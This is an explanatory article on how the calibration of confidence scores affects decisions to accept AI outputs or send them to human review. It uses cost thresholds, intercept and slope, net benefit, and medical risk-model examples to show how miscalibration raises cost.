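# Which kind of calibration matters when a model's confidence decides what a human reviews

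## How a confidence score decides what gets reviewed

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a system attaches to an output as the probability that the output is correct. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and which outputs are actually correct. In the usual sense, a system is calibrated if about 90% of the outputs it scores 0.9 are correct, about 60% of those it scores 0.6, and so on. Calibration also has several stricter and looser senses, and a system can meet one of them while failing another.

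The differences matter most when the score is used to make a decision. Many organisations now accept an AI system's output when its confidence is high and have a person check it when its confidence is low. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes an insurer that reads forms with Microsoft's document software and uses confidence to choose which extracted values need a human check. Human review fell by nearly half compared with earlier solutions. This is the vendor's own account. The software also sorted pages with over 97% accuracy and linked values to their source in the document, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from using the confidence score. Box, a file-storage company, similarly advises developers using its extraction tool to approve high-confidence values automatically, flag low-confidence ones for manual review, and track how often the high-confidence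 ones are correct.

The system accepts an output without human review if its confidence is at or above a threshold. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a person or to a stronger checker. Two numbers describe the result: coverage, the share of outputs that the system accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those accepted outputs.

### Escalation, deferral and abstention

Writers often use these three words interchangeably, but they differ on who decides a case when the model isn't allowed to act alone. Escalation is the general term for passing a case upwards, and the next checker need not be human. For example, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* describes a chain in which a small language model's answer is either accepted or replaced by a larger model's, and a human expert takes the case only if neither model's answer is good enough.

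Deferral means that the reviewer makes the decision. In *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), a model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks. Abstention means only that the system gives no answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. In the ranking and recommendation systems in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), an abstention is often followed by a default ranking or no automated intervention.

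A model can also be trained to abstain. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models that choose among listed answers, and distinguishes two mechanisms for abstaining. An operator can apply a threshold after the model has answered, and can move it at any time without retraining. Or the list can include "I don't know", and the model learns during training when to pick it. An application may use both.

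The loss from not accepting a model's prediction depends on who decides next. If nobody does, the loss is that of a missing answer, and if a reviewer does, it is the reviewer's time plus the reviewer's mistakes. Madras and colleagues prove that when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it is for a reviewer who is always right, the second problem reduces to a simpler one in which each deferral carries a fixed penalty. Their counterexample is a melanoma detector that performs badly on non-pigmented tumours, where deferring to a doctor doesn't help because the doctor performs even worse on them.

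### Where the number comes from

Some models produce probabilities as part of their normal operation. A classifier assigns a probability to each available answer, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the highest serves as its confidence. In an example from Allahyar and colleagues, a model handling a damaged parcel assigns 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalation and 0.04 to asking for more information. Its output is "refund", with a confidence of 0.64.

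Getting a confidence score from a language model that writes free text takes more work. These models produce text in small units called tokens, each with its own probability, and one family of methods builds a score from these probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D at the position of the answer letter and rescales them to add up to 1. A second family has the model write a percentage, such as "73%", next to its answer. A third draws several answers to the same question and uses the share that agree. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that methods of this third kind usually compare meanings, because the same answer can be worded differently, and that the amount of computation grows with the number of samples.

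Finally, a separate component can estimate confidence. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is true. They take little compute to run but require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems often lack. The insurer's software also uses a separate confidence model, and Filcik stresses that its score is not the language model's own report of how sure it is. Each family includes many methods. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 for medical consultation, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement and four use the model's own statements.

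None of these quantities is automatically the probability that an output is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer in nine samples out of ten has an agreement of 0.9. Perplexity, a common summary of token probabilities, starts at 1 and rises as the model becomes less sure. Such a score can rank outputs, but it has to be converted into a probability before it can be compared with a threshold of 0.95. How well the raw or converted numbers match actual accuracy has to be measured.

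### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose that a wrong output which gets through costs 20 units, that a review costs 1 unit whatever it finds, and that the reviewer is always right. Let p be the probability that an output is correct. Accepting it costs 20 × (1 − p) on average, since the loss of 20 arises only if the output is wrong. Escalating it costs 1 for certain. Accepting is no dearer than escalating when

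20 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, that is, when p ≥ 0.95.

For other costs, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. It is 0.90 if an error costs as much as 10 reviews, and 0.99 if an error costs as much as 100.

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes the optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems and a general relation between their error and rejection rates. Later authors usually set the cost of an error to 1. With a constant deferral cost c, which is 1/20 here, the system then predicts only if its confidence is at least 1 − c (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*).

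Medicine uses the same arithmetic, but sets the threshold on the probability that something is wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so they differed widely on how many unnecessary operations to accept. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 for each malignant tumour treated. A confidence threshold of 0.95 implies the same ratio, with up to 19 reviews of correct outputs for each error caught.

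The p in the derivation is the true probability that the output is correct, which no system can access. The system uses its confidence score in place of p, and calibration has to justify that substitution. The score only needs to fall on the same side of the threshold as p, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule depends only on which side the probability is on. An output is accepted whether p is 0.96 or 0.999, so an error between those values has no effect, but an error that moves an output from 0.93 to 0.96 crosses the threshold and changes the decision.

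Reviewing every output and accepting every output need no confidence score, so they serve as baselines. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewing every output costs 10,000 units, while accepting every output costs 20,000, at 20 units per error. With a perfect score, reviewers would see only the 1,000 wrong outputs, at a cost of 1,000 units. A confidence score is worth using only if it brings the total cost below 10,000 units, the lower of the two baselines.

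### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose now that half of the 10,000 outputs are easier, with 99% correct, and half are harder, with 81% correct, so 90% are correct overall. The table compares four scores, each with a threshold of 0.95. The AUROC column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

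| Score | Confidence, easier half | Confidence, harder half | AUROC | Result at 0.95 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.75 | accepts the easier half | 6,000 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | escalates everything | 10,000 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.75 | escalates everything | 10,000 |
| D | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.75 | accepts everything | 20,000 |

With score A, 50 errors get through, at a cost of 1,000 units, and 5,000 outputs are reviewed. Score B is calibrated in the usual sense, since 90% of the outputs with confidence 0.90 are correct, but it gives every output the same confidence and so saves nothing over reviewing them all. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Scores C and D rank the outputs exactly as A does and have the same AUROC, but their confidence values are wrong. At a fixed threshold, that is enough to eliminate the whole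 saving or to make the total cost twice that of full review.

Van Calster and colleagues show the same separation with a hypothetical case. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery. The same distinction applies to vendors' figures. Filcik reports that an update improved the accuracy of Microsoft's confidence scores by up to 14%, measured by AUROC. That is an improvement in ranking, so a customer who has set a threshold of 0.95 cannot tell from it whether 95% of the values at that level are right.

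The two defects need different repairs. Relabelling 0.94 as 0.99 and 0.60 as 0.81 turns C into A, and anyone with a sample of checked outputs can do it. No relabelling helps B, because its score contains no information about which half an output belongs to. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) argues more generally that recalibrating by only stretching or shifting the scale rarely changes the order of the outputs, so it does little to raise accuracy at a given coverage. This result assumes fixed coverage, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to neglect calibration. When costs set the threshold, relabelling can change coverage, and relabelling C cuts the total from 10,000 units to 6,000.

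### Three ways to set the threshold

An operator can set the threshold by deciding how bad an error is in units of review time, but many organisations cannot or will not do this. The operator can instead start from the review budget and send the least confident outputs to review until capacity runs out. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers this situation, where no precise cost for abstaining is available and the bottleneck is how fast people can process cases. A third option is to set a target error rate and accept as many outputs as possible while keeping errors among them below, say, 1%.

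Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best policy for all three problems accepts outputs whose expected loss is below a cutoff and rejects those above it. It may choose at random for outputs exactly at the cutoff. When the problem is stated in costs, the cutoff equals the cost of a review. With a budget or a target error rate, the cutoff depends on how expected loss is distributed across all incoming outputs.

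The three methods therefore depend on different properties of the score. A budget requires only that the score rank outputs in the right order. With capacity for 5,000 reviews, scores A, C and D all send the harder half to the reviewers and all end at 6,000 units. A cost-based threshold requires the scores to be accurate at the threshold. A target error rate requires a good ranking, to accept as many outputs as possible, and an accurate figure for the overall error rate of the accepted outputs, though each output need not be safe individually.

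Published figures show the size of that last difference. Allahyar and colleagues report what happens when a user of their GLiDE model acts only on confident answers. Without a threshold, 81.5% of answers are correct. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 67.9% of the answers, of which 95.0% are correct, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps 56.0%, of which 97.4% are correct. An operator with a 5% error target would choose 0.8. At 20 units per error, though, accepting answers with a 5% error rate costs an average of 1 unit each, the same as reviewing them, so a threshold of 0.8 saves nothing compared with reviewing every answer. The published figures imply that only about 84% of the answers between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct, so accepting them costs an average of more than 3 units each. The 5% average doesn't show this because it also includes the very reliable answers above 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces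 the total cost for 10,000 answers from 10,000 units to about 7,300.

Each of these thresholds relies on an estimate, which can be wrong by chance if it is based on few cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues guard against this in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*. Their system estimates how often it was right in similar past situations, and acts only if the lower bound of that estimate exceeds the reliability that the user has set.

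### How the notions of calibration differ

Definitions of calibration differ in how finely they check the confidence scale and the population. On the confidence scale, a definition may check only the average, the average and spread, the region that a threshold cuts off, or every level. It may check the population as a whole, each of a list of groups, or every single case. Van Calster and colleagues list four increasingly strict levels, called mean, weak, moderate and strong. The weak level corresponds to the intercept and slope in the table below. Work on fairness and learning theory has added the versions for groups.

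| Notion | Confidence scale | Population | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean calibration | average | everyone | Average confidence equals overall accuracy. |
| Calibration intercept and slope | average and spread | everyone | Confidence is neither shifted overall nor too extreme or too timid. |
| Cutoff calibration | every interval, including all above a threshold | everyone | Confidence matches accuracy on average over the interval. |
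| Moderate calibration | every level | everyone | Among outputs with confidence p, a share p is correct. |
| Multiaccuracy | average | each listed group | Mean calibration holds within the group. |
| Multicalibration | every level | each listed group | Moderate calibration holds within the group, even where groups overlap. |
| Strong calibration | every level | every case | Confidence equals the true probability for the case. |

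Cutoff and moderate calibration are equivalent when they hold perfectly, since an interval can be as narrow as one confidence level. They differ for scores that are only nearly calibrated, because small errors in opposite directions cancel within an interval but add up when counted level by level. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts them level by level, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels, or in practice over a handful of bins.

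A model's calibration can look quite different depending on the measure and the questions it covers. Allahyar and colleagues report that GLiDE's average confidence is 1.1 percentage points above its accuracy, and that its expected calibration error is 2.0% overall but 7.5% on knowledge questions alone. The last figure is the relevant one for a user who routes knowledge questions by confidence.

Strong calibration cannot be tested, because each case occurs once and is either right or wrong, so there is no share of correct results to compare with its confidence. The shortfall from strong calibration is called grouping loss, which is the variation in the true probability of being correct among cases that received the same confidence. Score B has a lot of grouping loss. It gives all 10,000 outputs a confidence of 0.90, which is correct for them as a whole but too low for half of them and too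 high for the other half.

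## Average confidence and its spread: intercept and slope

Strong calibration is unattainable, but an operator can measure the weaker forms on a sample of checked outputs. The methods come from medical statistics, where a model estimates a patient's risk of an event such as a heart attack within ten years. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sets out the four levels of calibration, from mean to strong, each of which implies the ones below it.

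Strong calibration requires correct predictions for every combination of patient characteristics in the model, and simulations indicate roughly how much data that would need. Each simulated patient had four characteristics with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. When a model was fitted to 10,000 patients and checked on another 10,000, its predictions had the right average and spread, but the event rates for individual combinations still scattered around them. The event rates matched the predictions only when fitting and checking each used 10 million patients. Real models have far more combinations, and nobody knows their true form.

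Weak calibration, which requires only the right average and spread, is by contrast too easy to achieve. A logistic regression fitted in the standard way is always weakly calibrated on the data used to fit it, whatever the model leaves out. In two simulations, one model left out a curved relationship between a characteristic and the risk, and another left out an interaction between two characteristics. Both had a perfect average and spread on the data used to fit them, but both were wrong at particular levels of risk. An intercept and slope are therefore informative only if they come from new cases. A model with the correct form, fitted to 100 patients, had a slope of 0.80 on 10,000 new ones, which means its predictions were too extreme.

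### The recalibration model

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 2.94 here. Weak calibration rests on a model that relates the logit of the confidence to the logit of the actual accuracy:

logit P(correct) = a + b × logit(confidence)

To estimate the intercept a and slope b, an analyst fits a logistic regression to outputs that someone has marked as correct or wrong, with the logit of the confidence as its only input. If a = 0 and b = 1, accuracy equals confidence.

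The documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, distinguishes two versions of this fit. Estimating a and b together gives the calibration slope, b, while fixing b at 1 and estimating only a gives the calibration intercept. The a from the joint fit describes accuracy at a confidence of 0.5, where the logit is zero, which is of little interest if nearly all outputs score above 0.8. The intercept with b fixed at 1 describes the overall level, and it is zero exactly when average confidence equals overall accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues, in their guidance on performance measures, compare the two faults to errors of height (probabilities too high or too low) and width (too wide or too narrow).

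The sign of the intercept depends on what counts as the event. Medical models usually predict something bad, while a confidence score predicts that an output is correct. Suppose an analyst instead takes "wrong" as the event and 1 − confidence as its predicted probability. Both logits then change sign, and the equation becomes

logit P(wrong) = −a + b × logit(1 − confidence)

If the event being predicted is changed from a correct output to an error, the intercept changes sign but the slope stays the same. An intercept of −1 therefore means overconfidence if the event is a correct output, but underconfidence if it is an error. A slope of 0.5 means the predictions are too extreme in either case.

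### Both faults at a threshold of 0.95

The table shows what different values of a and b mean for an operator who accepts outputs with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column gives the threshold the operator should use.

| Fault | a | b | Accuracy at confidence 0.95 | Confidence at which accuracy is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Too high | −1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
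| Too low | 1 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.875 |
| Too extreme | 0 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.997 |
| Too timid | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.813 |

For the second row, the logit of 0.95 is 2.94, and adding −1 gives 1.94, a probability of 0.875. The right threshold is the confidence whose logit is still 2.94 after subtracting 1. That logit is 3.94, so the threshold is 0.981. Accepting an output at 0.95 confidence costs 20 × 0.125 = 2.5 units on average, against 1 unit for a review. With a slope of 0.5, accepting it costs about 3.7 units.

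The two faults are easier to compare in odds. An intercept of −1 divides the odds by about 2.7 at every level of confidence, so 19 to 1 becomes 7 to 1. A slope of 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, so 19 to 1 becomes about 4.4 to 1, and the reduction grows as confidence rises. At a confidence of 0.99, actual accuracy is 0.973 with the wrong intercept but only 0.909 with the wrong slope. Thresholds for accepting outputs tend to be high, where a bad slope distorts confidence most.

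The accuracy at confidence 0.95 depends on the intercept as well as the slope. The table's row for a slope of 0.5 assumes that confidence and accuracy agree at 0.5. If they agreed at 0.90 instead, the same slope would give an accuracy of 0.929 at confidence 0.95, and the threshold for an accuracy of 0.95 would be 0.976. An operator who wants to move the threshold needs both the intercept and the slope from the joint fit.

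The two rows for underconfidence describe wasted reviews. With a slope of 2, for instance, 95% of outputs with a confidence of 0.813 are correct, so a threshold of 0.95 sends outputs with confidence between 0.813 and 0.95 to review unnecessarily.

### Why a correct average is not enough

Mean calibration does not help in choosing which outputs to review. A model can satisfy it by giving every patient the overall event rate, as Van Calster and colleagues point out in the hierarchy paper. Score B from the earlier example does this by assigning 0.90 to all 10,000 outputs.

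A score can also have the right average while being far too extreme. Suppose a system gives 8,000 of 10,000 outputs a confidence of 0.98 and the other 2,000 a confidence of 0.58. The average is 0.90, and 90% of the outputs are correct, so the calibration intercept is zero. But only 92% of the high-confidence outputs are correct, while 82% of the low-confidence ones are. Confidence is 6 points too high for 8,000 outputs and 24 points too low for 2,000, so the errors cancel in the average. The slope of 0.26 does show that the scores are too extreme. At a threshold of 0.95, the operator accepts the 8,000 high-confidence outputs expecting 2% of them to be wrong, but the actual error rate is 8%.

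Checking the slope as well closes this gap but leaves another. Consider a different score for 10,000 outputs:

| Confidence | Outputs | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 5,000 | 350 | 93.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,500 | 91 | 97.4% |
| 0.70 | 1,500 | 559 | 62.7% |

The fitted intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so this score is weakly calibrated. It is too high in the top group, too low in the middle and too high again at the bottom, but these deviations cancel out when a straight line is fitted on the logit scale. An operator who accepts the top group lets 350 errors through, at a cost of 7,000 units, and pays for 5,000 reviews. The total of 12,000 units is more than reviewing everything would cost. Moderate calibration rules this out, for reasons that concern how confidence behaves near the threshold.

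### Temperature scaling as a correction of the slope

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a neural network's confidence. A network computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before this conversion. If T is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together.

With two possible answers, dividing the raw scores by a temperature T also divides the logit of the confidence by T. This is the recalibration model with a = 0 and b = 1/T, so a temperature of 2 corrects a slope of 0.5. With more than two answers, the match is approximate because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability was spread over the other answers.

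Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't correct every score with a bad slope. Take the overextreme score above, treating its confidence as a two-answer probability. The best-fitting temperature is about 1.55. It lowers 0.98 to about 0.92, which matches the actual accuracy, but it also lowers 0.58 to 0.55, where the actual accuracy is 82%. Average confidence was correct before scaling and is about 5 points too low afterward. Fitting the intercept and slope together gives 0.92 and 0.82, which match the actual accuracies. Van Calster and colleagues call this logistic recalibration and note that it is similar to Platt scaling in machine learning.

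According to the hierarchy paper, adjusting the intercept corrects average confidence, and adjusting the intercept and slope together also corrects its spread. Neither adjustment guarantees moderate calibration, which may require refitting the whole model and re-examining any curved relationships.

### Two medical models checked on new patients

Medicine has good evidence on what these faults do to decisions, because researchers often test a published model on patients from another place. In *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, Collins and Altman (2012) compared two models on the records of two million patients from 364 British general practices. One was QRISK2, developed on British data, and the other was an adaptation of the American Framingham equation by NICE, the body that issued clinical guidance. Doctors at the time treated a ten-year risk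 of 20% as high.

QRISK2 was well calibrated except in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. The Framingham equation overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at nearly every age. As a result, at the 20% threshold, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110 (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

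They give an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, and use the pair to argue that a well-calibrated model can be more useful than one that ranks slightly better. The original study, by Collins and Altman, doesn't support that order. It reports an AUROC about 0.02 higher for QRISK2 in both men and women. The example still shows why calibration matters, because a ranking difference of 0.02 or less is a poor explanation for Framingham selecting nearly twice as many men. Collins and Altman also found that Framingham at a 20% threshold selected about as many men, and about as many later cases, as QRISK2 at 15%. For men, then, most of Framingham's error was a shift in predicted risk, and moving the threshold would have corrected much of it.

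A single shift would not correct the Framingham predictions for women, because the error changed with age. Women's actual risk curved upwards with age, while the predictions rose in a straight line.

The second case has both faults. *External validation and extension of a diagnostic model* (Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues, 2017) tested a model for obstructive coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck who were having their arteries examined. The calibration intercept was −1.04 (95% confidence interval −1.10 to −0.97) and the slope was 0.63 (0.58 to 0.69). The event is disease, so the negative intercept means the model overestimated risk. On average, the actual odds were about a third of the predicted odds. Predictions ranged from practically 0% to 100%, while the observed share of patients with the disease ranged only from 5% to 75%.

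The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, although a model developed in a population with less disease might be expected to underestimate it. Van Calster and colleagues note that 31% of the patients used to develop the model had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. Edlinger and colleagues found that every characteristic the model used, above all chest pain, had a weaker effect in Innsbruck than in the model. The model also ranked patients less well, with an AUROC of 0.69 when they had expected 0.80 for patients like these. Re-estimating the effects lowered the highest prediction to about 85% but raised the AUROC only to 0.70.

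### Net benefit

An intercept of −1.04 is plainly bad, but it gives no indication of whether doctors would do better without the model. For that, medical researchers use net benefit. It counts the patients whom the model correctly flags, subtracts a weighted count of those it flags wrongly, and divides by the number of patients:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N

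Here t is the risk threshold for acting. The weight is the odds of t, and it sets how much a false alarm counts relative to a true one. At the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery, for example, a false alarm counts 1/9 as much as a true one.

For a confidence score, a positive is an escalated output. A confidence threshold of 0.95 means escalating at an error probability of 0.05, which gives a weight of 1/19. This follows from the costs used throughout, since reviewing a correct output wastes 1 unit and catching an error saves 19 units (the 20 it would have cost, less 1 for the review). For 10,000 outputs with 1,000 errors, the total cost is 20,000 − 190,000 × net benefit, so policies rank in the same order by net benefit as by cost.

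Net benefit has two natural baselines. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. Acting on everybody has a positive net benefit if the threshold is below the event rate and a negative one if it is above. A model with a lower net benefit than the better baseline does harm, because people would decide better without it. Doctors and patients disagree about the right threshold, so researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds.

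### When a miscalibrated score is worse than none

Van Calster and Vickers (2015) used simulation in *Calibration of risk prediction models* to find out when miscalibration does this kind of harm. Their models had a single predictor, normally distributed with a mean of 0 among people without the event and a mean from 0.25 to 4 among people with it, which produced AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They set the event rate to 1%, 20% or 70% and simulated 500,000 people for each combination, so chance had almost no effect on the results.

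They had constructed the populations, so they could calculate everyone's true risk and then distort it. They shifted the risks up or down using calibration intercepts from −2 to 2. They made the risks too extreme or too moderate using slopes from 0.25 to 2, while holding the calibration intercept at zero. None of these changes affected the ranking, so each distorted model had the same AUROC as its undistorted counterpart.

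Miscalibration always reduced net benefit. Whether it did actual harm depended on its direction and on which side of the event rate the threshold lay:

| Fault | Threshold below the event rate | Threshold above the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk underestimated | can be worse than treating everyone | no harm |
| Risk overestimated | no harm | can be worse than treating no one |
| Too extreme | can be worse than treating everyone | can be worse than treating no one |
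| Too timid | no harm | no harm |

One point on their curves can be calculated from the set-up, using an event rate of 20%, an AUROC of 0.76 and a threshold of 10%. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80/9 = 0.111, and the perfectly calibrated model reaches 0.126. With a calibration intercept of 1, so that it underestimates risk, the same model gets 0.103, which is worse than treating everyone without a model.

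The pattern follows from what a model can add in each situation. When the threshold is below the event rate, the sensible default is to treat everyone, so a model is useful only if it finds people who can safely go without treatment. If it underestimates risk, it exempts people who needed treatment. When the threshold is above the event rate, the default is to treat no one, and a model that overestimates risk selects people who shouldn't be treated. A model whose predictions are too close to the average exempts or selects too few people in either situation, but the ones it picks are the right ones, since their true risk is even further from the average than predicted. Such a model achieves less than it could but never does worse than the default.

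Miscalibration did less damage when the model discriminated better and when the threshold was close to the event rate. The threshold matters partly because a model with the right average but the wrong spread still makes correct predictions somewhere near the event rate, so miscalibration does no damage if the threshold is set at that point. With a slope of 0.25 and an event rate of 20%, that point was a predicted risk of 28%.

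The ovarian tumour model ADNEX shows that good discrimination can limit the harm from miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. The calibration intercept was 0.81, so the model underestimated risk, which is dangerous when the threshold is well below the event rate, as their 10% threshold was. But the AUROC was 0.91, and the model's net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery on everyone. Recalibration raised the model's net benefit only to 0.444.

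A second set of simulations compared a perfectly calibrated old model with a new one that had an extra predictor. The new model ranked better, with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.76 in the main example, but it could still have a lower net benefit if it was miscalibrated. This could happen even when the miscalibration consisted of predictions too close to the average, although that error never made a model worse than the two baselines. A vendor's update that raises the AUROC of a confidence score can likewise leave customers worse off if they keep their old threshold.

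Van Calster and Vickers also give a real case. After chemotherapy for metastatic testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation brings no benefit if the remaining tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 Norwegian patients to build a model that predicts benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The share with benign tissue was 52% in the Norwegian group and 27% in Indiana. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the slope in Indiana was 0.53.

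The model did harm on both sides of the event rate, as the simulations predict for such a low slope. It did worse than classifying everyone as benign at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than classifying no one as benign at thresholds from 0.65 to 0.90. Only the upper range matters in practice, because a surgeon would want a high probability of benign tissue before leaving it in place. In that range, patients would have been better off if the surgeon had ignored the model and operated on all of them. Recalibrating the model removed the harm, but the recalibration used the calibration curve from the same Indiana patients. The result therefore shows what a good correction can achieve, and a correction carried over to new patients might achieve less.

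### Overconfidence compared with full review

This surgical decision has the same structure as accepting an AI system's output. In both, high confidence leads to leaving something alone, doing so wrongly is a serious mistake, and the safe alternative is to intervene every time. In the running example, accepting an output is justified only if its probability of error is at most 5%, but 10% of outputs are wrong. Reviewing everything is therefore a better baseline than accepting everything, and the main danger is overconfidence, which here means underestimating the risk of error.

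The overextreme score, with confidences of 0.98 and 0.58, causes this harm. At a threshold of 0.95, the operator accepts 8,000 outputs, of which 8% are wrong. Those 640 errors cost 12,800 units, and the 2,000 reviews bring the total to 14,800.

| Policy | Errors caught | Correct outputs reviewed | Net benefit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 1,000 | 0 | 0.100 | 1,000 |
| Score A | 950 | 4,050 | 0.074 | 6,000 |
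| Review everything | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.053 | 10,000 |
| Overextreme score | 360 | 1,640 | 0.027 | 14,800 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |

The overextreme score has some value as a ranking, since the outputs sent to review are wrong more than twice as often as those accepted. An organisation that compared it only with accepting everything would see a saving of 5,200 units, but using the score costs 4,800 units more than full review. After logistic recalibration, its two confidence values become 0.92 and 0.82. Both are below the threshold, so every output goes to review and the cost returns to 10,000 units. Recalibration removes the harm here but produces no saving, because neither of the score's two groups of outputs was safe enough to accept.

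Underconfidence can't do this kind of harm at these costs, because at worst it sends everything to review. It can when errors cost less. Suppose an error costs only 5 units, which puts the threshold at 0.80. Accepting all 10,000 outputs now costs 5,000 units, which makes it the better baseline. Score C from the earlier example gives the harder half of the outputs a confidence of 0.60, although 81% of that half are correct. It sends all 5,000 to review and lets 50 errors through among the rest, for a total of 5,250 units. An operator therefore needs to know whether the actual error rate is above or below the tolerated one before deciding which kind of miscalibration to guard against. The answer can change after deployment if the error rate does.

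### What to report

The 2024 guidance on performance measures comes from STRATOS, an international initiative on the design and analysis of observational studies. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures and recommend four things as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the version published in a medical journal in December 2025, has the same list.

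The calibration intercept and slope are not on the list of recommended measures. The paper that gives the list accepts reporting them but considers them a partial assessment that is hard to interpret. It takes a similar view of expected calibration error, which doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. A calibration plot shows actual against predicted frequency over the whole scale, so it would make the problem with the weakly calibrated score above easy to see. The 2016 hierarchy paper recommended reporting the intercept and slope alongside the plot because they need less data. It recommends at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate them, and at least 200 of each to draw a flexible curve. If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer would need to check about 1,000 randomly chosen outputs for the intercept and slope, and about 2,000 for the curve.

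The guidance is much more critical of classification measures, such as the share of correct decisions at a given threshold. These measures are improper, so a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones. For example, recalibrating ADNEX lowered its accuracy at the 10% threshold from 79% to 69% but slightly raised its net benefit. The recalibrated model found more of the cancers but also recommended more unnecessary operations. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally, whereas a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times worse.

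The distortion is even greater in the running example. Accepting everything is the right decision for 90% of the outputs but costs 20,000 units. Using score A leads to the right decision for only 59% of them but costs 6,000.

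## Calibration at the threshold

Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold an output falls, so much of the calibration curve can be wrong without affecting the expected loss. For example, if the threshold is above 0.80, outputs with confidence 0.60 that are correct 80% of the time go to review either way. However, a small calibration error near the threshold can increase that loss substantially.

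### The cost of a wrong confidence

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give an exact formula for this. Let c(p) be the actual accuracy of outputs with confidence p. At the costs used here, miscalibration adds the following average cost to each output with confidence p:

regret(p) = 20 × |c(p) − 0.95| if p and c(p) fall on opposite sides of 0.95, and 0 otherwise.

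Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the decision of someone who knows c(p). The factor of 20 is the cost of an error.

The score with a calibration intercept of −1 and a slope of 1 is a convenient test, because its confidence is too high at every level:

| Confidence | Actual accuracy | Gap | Decision at 0.95 | Best decision | Regret per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.768 | 0.132 | escalate | escalate | 0 |
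| 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.075 | accept | escalate | 1.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.922 | 0.048 | accept | escalate | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.017 | accept | accept | 0 |

At a confidence of 0.95, the formula gives 20 × 0.075 = 1.5 units, the same as the earlier difference between accepting and reviewing. The largest gap in the table causes no loss, because the operator escalates those outputs anyway.

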